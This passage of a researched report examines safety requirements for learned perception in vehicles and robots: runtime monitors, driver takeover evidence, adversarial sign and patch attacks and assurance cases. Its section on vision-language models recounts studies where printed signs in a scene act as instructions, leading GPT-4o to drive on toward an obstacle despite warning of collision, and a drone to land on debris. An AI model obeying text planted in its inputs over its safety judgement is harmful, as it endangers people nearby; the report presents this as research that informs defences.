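y ≥ kx + b

where y is the height of the obstacle, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect anything at least half a metre high within 40 metres. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 78 kilometres per hour. If it must also stop for objects 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed range falls to 20 metres and the top speed to about 53. The monitor's blind spots thus become a speed limit, which is a requirement that engineers can enforce.

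The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists. The algorithm cannot read a sign or distinguish a child from a bin, and the original design can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this design can be too cautious even when the learned detector makes no mistakes. They propose letting the monitor use lane boundaries found by another network, so that the car need not stop for objects beside its path. They derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds, including when the lane network and the obstacle detector exchange no data. But both networks may use the same sensors, so glare could still affect both.

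### When monitor and model miss the same thing

The objection to monitoring is that a monitor may tend to fail on the same images that defeat the model. If so, its average detection rate is a poor guide to how well it works when it has to act. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, for example, the network was wrong 82% of the time under the heaviest image noise. The monitor that read the network's internal signals rejected only 6% of those errors, along with 46% of the correct results.

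*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs for the same task failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found substantial shared failures in 48 versions of the same program written by AI coding agents, though diversity among the versions helped.

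Using a second network as the monitor is a weak defence. If each network misses one person in 1,000, the correlation between their errors would have to be about 0.009 for both to miss the same person only once in 100,000. Gottschalk and colleagues found it hard to get the correlation below 0.5. They could force it to zero during training, but each network then became less accurate.

One option is for the monitor to use a different method from the component it checks. In *Safe Perception* (2022), a monitor based on written rules caught most of the objects that a learned lidar detector had missed, and the few it also missed were heavily occluded. But the monitor and the detector used the same lidar, so both would miss an object that reflects no laser light back to the sensor.

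Another is to use a different sensor, and here there are now measurements on real roads. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Their counts show how well the lidar would do as a monitor for the camera:

| Distance | Missed by camera | Share of these found by lidar | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent |
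|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 72% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 54% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 43% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 24% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the two sensors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. Within 10 metres the correlation is about 0.16, far lower than the correlation between the image networks. If two sensors that each missed one person in 1,000 had this correlation, they would both miss the same person in about one case in 6,000. The second sensor would catch 84% of the first one's misses, which is useful but short of 99%.

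Across all distances, the lidar found only 36% of the pedestrians the camera missed. These results come from learned detectors working on single frames, and many of the objects are small or partly hidden, so a finished car should do better. The figures also don't separate good weather from bad. Their main value is in showing a method developers can use, which is to count the misses that a camera and a lidar share, at each distance and for each kind of object, and put those counts in the safety case instead of assuming that the two sensors fail independently.

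### Monitors and deliberate attacks

An input monitor is likely to miss a deliberate attack if the altered image still resembles familiar data. A sticker on a sign, for example, may be conspicuous to a person but hardly changes the brightness or saturation of the whole image. Dario and colleagues class adversarial examples among the errors that occur on familiar-looking data, and leave their detection to monitors that use the model's internal signals or outputs.

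Monitors that read the model's signals may do better, but the results for natural errors don't show that they will. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only natural variation, and they warn that an attacker could design an image to fool both the detector and the model that checks it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile networks, finds the same gap in existing theoretical guarantees. They assume that the monitor makes either no errors or random ones, but an attacker who can corrupt its measurements causes errors that aren't random.

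A physical-outcome monitor with its own sensor is harder to fool through the camera, because an alteration designed for a neural network doesn't change the distance a laser measures. The monitor is still vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with the laser. A detection rate measured on natural errors should therefore not count towards a requirement for resistance to attack. That requirement needs a separate test by people who know the monitor is there.

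## Do people intervene in time?

Runtime monitors miss some errors, so a safety requirement may rely on a person to catch the rest. How much this reduces risk depends on how often people step in before the harm occurs. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where researchers have measured how quickly drivers take control and investigators have reconstructed crashes in which nobody did.

### Taking over after a warning

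Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. They measured from the warning, or from the visible hazard if there was no warning, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same experiment show some of the reasons:

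| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A warning sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and warning sounds come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice matters most for requirements, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. The published average takeover times are therefore probably shorter than a driver's first on the road.

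Drivers who take over slowly could sometimes have done so faster. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, where drivers had time to check their mirrors first. Faster takeovers aren't always better, since drivers under time pressure sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to crashes, which come from the slowest drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds of warning, nearly twice that average. If the drivers' times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about 5% of such drivers would still not have touched the controls when a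 7-second warning ran out, and 0.8% would need more than 10 seconds.

Drivers also need time to respond effectively once they have the controls. The recommended warning times in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds in total. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds and 500 metres in 15. The system must therefore recognise its limit several hundred metres ahead. It can do this for the end of a mapped motorway section, but not for a stationary car that its detector has missed.

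### When nothing warns the driver

A detector that misses an object usually gives no warning, so the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to react to it.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested whether drivers intervene in time, using 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The study attributes these crashes to drivers expecting the car to avoid the object.

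Only 72% of the 76 drivers avoided a crash, far below the 90% needed for controllability class C2. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if nine in ten drivers could cope, about eight of the 76 would have crashed, not 21. The accepted test with twenty drivers would have exposed the problem, but only if the testers had first given the drivers half an hour of uneventful automation. At a 72% success rate, all twenty would avoid a crash in only about one in 600 such tests.

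In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They kept the 6,206 in which the driver was only following a lane or another car. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so many of these drivers were evidently watching.

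In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. Some further drop is to be expected because brakes take time to work, but a requirement cannot treat the driver's first touch of the pedal as the end of the danger.

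### The test driver in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a supervisor whose job was to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour at night when a woman began to cross the road with a bicycle. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The supervisor, who was looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

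At 45 miles per hour, the car would cover about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop. The supervisor may not have been able to see the pedestrian as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In one second the car would cover 20 metres, which was too short a distance for her to do either.

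Uber's software did not apply emergency braking to reduce the force of an imminent collision, and left that to the supervisor. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

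In *Death By Uber 4*, the human factors specialist Green objects to that order. The car had completed the route 72 times without incident, and Green considers the loss of vigilance inevitable after so much routine. Green's view is more useful for writing a requirement because, whoever was to blame, a safety case that assumed a consistently alert supervisor would have used the wrong probability.

### Crashes with driver assistance

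The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has examined far more cases. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was initially said to be in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

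| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half the drivers thus had at least five seconds, well above the average takeover time in experiments. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. They had all met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement at the time. Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did not act.

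In 55 crashes in the more detailed part of the analysis, the driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by turning the wheel, without realising it, while the car continued to control its own speed. In 43 of these, the crash happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver turned the wheel and then resumed it.

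This evidence doesn't show how often drivers fail to intervene. NHTSA's files contain only crashes, so they omit drivers who braked in time, while drivers who should have intervened and didn't are missing from Wang and Zhou's recordings, which contain only takeovers. Assigning a controllability class requires the share of all dangerous events that drivers handle successfully, which neither source provides. The crash files do show that a visible hazard and several spare seconds are not enough to assume that a driver will react.

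In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, to strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, citing the agency's preliminary tests and crashes that happened after the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. If a requirement relies on an attention check to justify a lower integrity level, the driver should not be able to turn that check off.

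### A glance that resets the timer

Newer cars use a camera to track the driver's eyes, which should work better than sensing hands on the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which has such a camera. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at over 70 miles per hour hit a stationary car at night. The crashes killed three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

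In the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen. The driver glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances were too short for the driver to recognise the stopped car, but each one reset the timer that would have triggered an alert. A monitor that totalled the time spent looking away over the whole five seconds would have recorded 80%.

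The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired and probably using a phone. The monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants national performance requirements for these monitors, and notes that the European car-testing programme Euro NCAP and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) already have stricter tests.

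In both cases, the car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, so the scene was much like the one on the test track. In a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KVIA, Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the equipment worked as designed but the design relied on the drivers to watch the road, and they were not watching.

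### Remote staff

A company that runs driverless cars may have staff who can advise the cars remotely. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

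The car was stationary and could have waited, so time was not the problem, and the human assistant had a working way to intervene. The assistant's answer made a safe situation dangerous. Under the earlier formula for supervisors, this was a needless intervention prompted by the car.

Remote staff are even less useful when something happens suddenly. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour struck a student in Santa Monica, the car itself braked. The remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistance may be valuable for getting a stopped car moving again, but it should not count towards controllability in a sudden event.

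School buses have remained a problem for Waymo. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026.

### Better automation, less attention

Researchers call one explanation for these failures the irony of automation. As automation becomes more reliable, people have less reason to watch it, so they pay less attention and are less able to take over when it fails.

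Evidence from everyday use supports the first half of this. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* compared adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance, with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. Drivers using cruise control were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, but those using Pilot Assist were. In a survey of regular users reported by The Autopian, 53% of those with General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. People's answers may not match their behaviour, and different kinds of driver may buy each system, but the differences are large.

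Invented figures show what this can do to a safety target:

| Dangerous errors | Share the driver fails to correct | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 hours | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| One in 1,000 hours | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| One in 1,000 hours | 28%, as on the test track | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One in 100,000 hours | 100% | 10⁻⁵ |

In the second row, a tenfold improvement in the technology brings no benefit, and in the third it makes the car more dangerous. The car is safest in the last row, although the driver never helps. The irony of automation is therefore a problem mainly for systems that are reliable enough for people to stop watching but still need them to step in. No study here has measured how the share of uncorrected errors changes as a system improves, so engineers cannot yet calculate which levels of reliability cause this problem.

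This is a problem for ISO 26262, under which engineers assign the controllability class during the hazard analysis, before they know how well the finished component will perform. A later update that halves the detector's miss rate could also make drivers less attentive. It seems sensible to treat the class as an assumption and recheck it after every major update.

### Keeping the driver ready, or doing without

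Manufacturers can respond by monitoring the driver more strictly. A monitor that added up short glances would probably have alerted the driver in San Antonio. But the test-track drivers who crashed were looking at the object, so even a perfect eye tracker would have classified them as attentive. Driver monitoring can justify some credit against distraction, but much less against the mistaken belief that the car will handle the situation.

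Longer warnings help only when the system can detect that it is about to reach a limit, so they do nothing for silent failures. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the warning exceeds the time the driver needs, but worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early warning for a false alarm. They recommend adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict how much time that driver will need.

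The most convincing reply is to design the car to reach a safe state without the driver's help. Level 4 systems like Waymo's are meant to handle failures and stop on their own, so the requirement doesn't have to count on a driver stepping in. After the Tempe crash, Uber took a step in this direction by letting Volvo's automatic braking work again while its own system was driving.

A safe stop still depends on detecting the need for one, and somebody has to decide when the car may set off again. For the school bus, the requirement might say that the car must stay stopped until two assistants independently confirm that the road is clear. But two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake, so the operator would have to measure how often this happens.

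### What tests with alert volunteers can support

People who volunteer for a driving study know that researchers are watching them, and they usually expect something to happen. Suppose that 99% of attentive drivers can control a certain failure, but only 30% of inattentive ones can. A test with alert volunteers would suggest class C1. If drivers on the road are inattentive 15% of the time, the true share is

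0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.89

which puts the hazard in C3. All twenty alert volunteers would succeed in about four tests out of five, so the result would usually look like good evidence. Adding more volunteers would only make the wrong figure more precise.

Short tests are much better suited to faults in a car that the driver is steering, such as the steering failures that fka studied. Those drivers already have their hands and eyes on the task, and the main thing to avoid is letting them practise. For automation that people supervise, a fair test would use ordinary owners who have had the system for weeks, give no warning of the failure and count only each person's first event. Such a test is expensive and hard to run safely. Without one, C3 is the prudent class for a silent failure of supervised automation.

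The size of the credit for human reactions also matters. Suppose the warehouse workers grow used to the robot. If the requirement assumed that half of them would jump clear and none did, injuries would double. If it assumed that 95 in 100 would and only 80 did, injuries would quadruple. A requirement that takes a large credit for human reactions is very sensitive to a small loss of attention. To meet the higher assumption, workers who have walked past the robot every day for months would still have to jump clear 95 times in 100.

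## Do attacks on a model lead to accidents in a complete system?

A wrong output from a learned component causes harm only if the rest of the system acts on it and nobody intervenes. If attacks that fool a model usually cause accidents too, it makes sense to require every learned component to resist attack. But if other sensors, tracking and braking prevent most of those accidents, engineers can use a threat analysis to limit the requirement to the attacks that would still cause one.

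### From the model to the roadside

Most research measures an attack's success by the share of images the model gets wrong. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that attacks on a model typically aim to make a detector miss an object, while attacks on a whole vehicle often aim to make it crash. Researchers have studied attacks on whole vehicles much less, and the taxonomy counts 18 papers on cars and three on drones.

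Printed attacks already lose some of their effect against models they were not designed for. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined three established ways of altering a traffic sign so that a detector misses it. The original papers reported success rates of 60% to 99% against the model each attack was designed for. Against other models, the rates ranged from 19% to 90% and averaged 52%. These rates are still high, but they don't measure whether a car would have stopped.

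### Following the error to the brakes

An earlier study from the same group at the University of California, Irvine, did trace detection errors through to a car's behaviour. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road. Then they ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and deleted its detections of the sign at the measured miss rates.

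The attacks fooled the detectors up to 71% of the time, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. One reason is the tracker, which starts following a sign after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a run of misses. Distance matters even more. The altered signs worked best from far away, where a sign fills only a few pixels, and much less well at the point where the car had to start braking. The results for one attack on the detector YOLOv5 show how sharply the effect falls:

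| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the detector missed it |
|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 96% |
| 25–30 m | 52% |
| 20–25 m | 12% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% |

At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. By the time the car is that close to the sign, the detector has found it many times. A car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres, and the detector cannot yet find the sign from that distance. In the simulation, the car that braked harder always stopped, while the other ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another, although the detector and the altered sign were the same.

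Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance. Average success against the detectors rose from about 55% to 74%, while the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from zero to about 70%. A model-level score is therefore a poor guide to danger, since it overstated the danger from the original signs and understated how much the redesign increased it.

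The original result of zero may also be too favourable, because the simulation deleted detections at random within each stretch of road. The misses caused by an altered sign probably come in runs, which are more likely to make a tracker lose the sign.

Attacks that hid a pedestrian were more damaging even before they were redesigned. With an existing pattern printed on clothing, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. The car relied on camera detection alone. A lidar would probably detect a person whatever they were wearing, so adding one should help a good deal. It would help much less with a stop sign, because lidar can detect the board but generally cannot read it.

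The effect also doesn't necessarily shrink when the attack targets the tracker. *ControlLoc* (2024) tested such an attack in simulation on Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system. The car crashed or made a needless emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average, and never did so without the attack. The tracker normally protects the car by keeping a record of objects, but here it recorded them in the wrong positions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites another case, in which patterns on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

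Some newer cars replace the chain of separate functions with one learned planner that turns sensor data into a path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printable patches on planners of this type, using recorded drives. For one planner, the share of paths with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single recorded drive, its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Most of the attacked paths still avoided a collision. These planners had a noticeable collision rate even without an attack, so they are not yet ready for use in a finished car.

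### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. For several years afterwards, researchers who tested commercial cars tested only one model each. Wang and colleagues tested four models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They drove each car past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park and checked whether the car's display showed each sign.

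They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, it missed the sign every time. Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with the 52% that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models.

This is the best evidence that laboratory attacks often fail on real products, but an attack that fails three times in a row could still work up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. The test also measured only what appeared on the display, not whether a car would have braked, so even the two successes don't establish that an accident would follow.

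The low speed also matters because three of the four cars tested kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its position. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute later. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once.

If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent opportunities, its chance of success is

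hiding a sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five opportunities and x = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. A 50% success rate against the model could therefore mean that the attack almost always fails against the complete system or almost always succeeds. If the outcomes at successive opportunities are closely linked, as they may well be for an unchanging sign, both figures are closer to 50%.

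The same formula suggests that the car-park tests understate how often hiding attacks would succeed at higher speeds. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, the speed of the tests, but under four seconds at 30 miles per hour. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second intervals, it succeeds about 9% of the time at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one.

Later results fit the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on two commercial cars, and 97% of the runs succeeded, with ten runs per scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that wasn't there. A car that acted on the false speed limit might slow abruptly in fast traffic. A requirement needs separate limits for hiding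 and faking attacks, because the memory that protects a car from hidden signs also exposes it to fake ones.

### When text in the scene acts as an instruction

Some robots and experimental cars now use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction in words directly into movement. This design leaves fewer separate functions to compensate for a mistake. It also gives attackers a new method, since the model may treat words in the scene as part of its instructions.

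Ordinary patches also work on these models. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) placed a printed patch near a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a patch sent a different arm to a position the attacker chose, and the arm stayed there until the researchers removed the patch.

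The second study also shows why such tests need a comparison with a harmless patch. On a standard set of robot tasks, 79.3% of attempts failed with its printed patches when the attacker had no access to the model. But 39.5% failed with a harmless patch and 23.5% with none, so about half of the failures under attack might have happened with any unfamiliar object in view. A task can also fail without endangering anyone. Neither success rate distinguishes an arm that freezes, which may be safe, from one that swings towards a worker.

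Misleading text is a common weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which written words in the scene cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether such words could also take over a vehicle's decisions. They put a second vehicle in front of a small robotic car, so that the right decision was to stop, and added a printed sign telling the car to proceed. The table gives the share of photographs in which each model chose to drive on:

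| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers scored decisions on photographs and did not count crashes, but they also ran a simulated drone through a complete emergency landing. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof marking it as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

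GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these rates may not hold for current models. The tests also gave a general-purpose model direct control of the vehicle. A distance sensor with its own connection to the brakes would have stopped the robotic car regardless of the sign. It would have helped less with the drone's task of choosing a suitable roof.

An attack can also change a vehicle's path without making it much more dangerous. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the typed instructions given to two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, for example with misspellings and scrambled words. In simulated driving, the corrupted text pushed the cars significantly off their expected course in 72% of clips for the first model and 48% for the second. In a separate test on recorded scenes, the collision rate for the first model rose from 9.8% to 15.6% in cases where the attack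 had made the predicted path worse. When the attack changed the model's stated reasoning instead, the collision rate fell slightly.

Both models mostly did not follow malicious instructions in clean text, unlike the models that followed printed signs. Simple software that corrected the spelling before the text reached the first model cut the attacks' overall success rate against its reasoning from 84% to 43%. This defence suits typed instructions but would not protect against a correctly spelled sign.

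A vehicle can't ignore all writing either. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, but in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. In a landing example, it rejected a "Safe to land" message because people were on the roof. Burbano and colleagues also argue that a vehicle must judge whether an instruction suits its situation, since it can't verify the identity of every road worker who holds up a sign. This seems the right aim, but it makes the defence depend on the same kind of learned judgement that the attack exploits.

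### Does resistance to attack make a component less safe?

Engineers could require resistance to attacks everywhere as a precaution if it had no drawbacks, but a note in ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests that it conflicts severely with functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the two sets of properties "contradictory", but gives no evidence and leaves the matter to a wider judgement about whether the system is suitable. Elsewhere, the same document recommends a group of training methods, including adversarial training, against noise and device failures as well as malicious inputs. "Contradictory" is therefore too strong as a general rule, although resistance does conflict with accuracy.

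Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained it theoretically in 2018. In a simplified version of their explanation, a network must decide between two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature of the image matches the correct label 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weak features equals 0.3 times the correct label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the average of 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero and the network is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 moves the average to −0.3, and the network is then right 0.1% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a network that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. This network resists the attack because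 it ignores the weak features, even though they are useful in ordinary conditions.

Training a network to resist attacks can make it much less accurate. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.5% and under 58% for the two provably robust networks in the 2026 verification competition. Training for provable robustness usually reduces accuracy more than training against known attacks, so these losses are towards the high end.

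Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a hardened stop-sign detector misses two ordinary signs in 10,000 instead of one, but misses 20% of altered signs instead of 90%. If a is the share of signs that someone has altered, hardening reduces the total number of misses only when

0.7 × a > 0.0001 × (1 − a)

which means more than about one altered sign in 7,000. In a country with a million stop-controlled junctions, attackers would have to alter more than 140 signs that carry average traffic. With fewer, the hardened detector would miss more signs overall. The calculation treats every miss as equally dangerous, though, and an attacker would probably choose a busy junction with poor visibility.

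This favours threat analysis over a blanket robustness requirement, at least where hardening a model reduces its accuracy on normal inputs. Engineers may also be able to protect against attacks in other parts of the system. For example, a map of junctions or earlier braking can limit the effect of an altered sign without making the detector worse at reading normal ones.

### What an absence of accidents can show

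Researchers staged all the attacks described here, in simulators, laboratories and controlled road tests. Accident records are a poor basis for deciding whether to pay for protection, because they may not show that an attack caused an accident. An investigator may find that a car missed a sign but be unable to tell why, and any alteration to the sign may be gone by then.

Even a perfect record with no attacks would be weak evidence about the future, because attackers can deliberately change the conditions and keep trying until something works. Wang and colleagues' redesigned stop signs show this directly, since a safety case based on the original signs would have cited a violation rate of zero.

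Sceptics reasonably answer that somebody who wants to cause a crash has easier methods, such as stealing the stop sign. This is a reason for a threat analysis to rate some attackers as unlikely. But a stolen sign endangers everyone who passes, and human drivers may notice and report it. An altered sign can look normal to people and affect only cars with a similar detector, so it may stay in place for longer.

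An attacker may not want a crash. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies attacks that lead a self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choosing while it appears to drive normally. A passenger could be seriously harmed this way without a collision, and the car would still pass a test that counted only collisions.

Testers therefore need to state which harm, which attackers and which version of the whole system a test of resistance covers. In the simulation, gentler braking made an altered stop sign more dangerous, so a software update that makes a car brake more gently would call for a new attack test even if the detector had not changed.

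## Should an argued assurance case or a fixed set of rules decide whether the requirements are enough?

Protection, performance tests, human reactions and attack trials each produce a different kind of evidence, and someone has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe. Under fixed rules, an assessor checks the system against requirements that a standard sets for all products of its kind. With an assurance case, the developer argues why the particular system is safe, and the assessor judges the argument.

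### Why some engineers would replace the tables

Fixed rules have clear advantages. Two assessors with the same checklist should reach the same result, competitors face the same demands, and an authority can point to the clause a manufacturer broke. A small company can also find out what it has to do without writing its own argument.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the German AI testing and auditing project ExamAI, argue that the rules of functional safety don't carry over to learned components. The existing standards use a table to assign software development measures to each integrity level, and a committee could in principle write a similar table for neural networks. But the standards have never defined how effective the software measures must be, and the failure rates attached to each level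 apply only to random hardware faults. Nobody can therefore check whether a new measure for neural networks is as effective as the existing ones for software.

If the committee applied the failure rates to neural networks anyway, most networks would not meet them. A SIL 4 function may fail in no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken the usual precautions.

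Rules also rely on unstated assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple. An emergency stop fits that assumption because it works in much the same way in every factory, but a robot that swerves around people has to predict where they will go. In an open yard, it may also meet cyclists, whom nobody considered when writing the rule.

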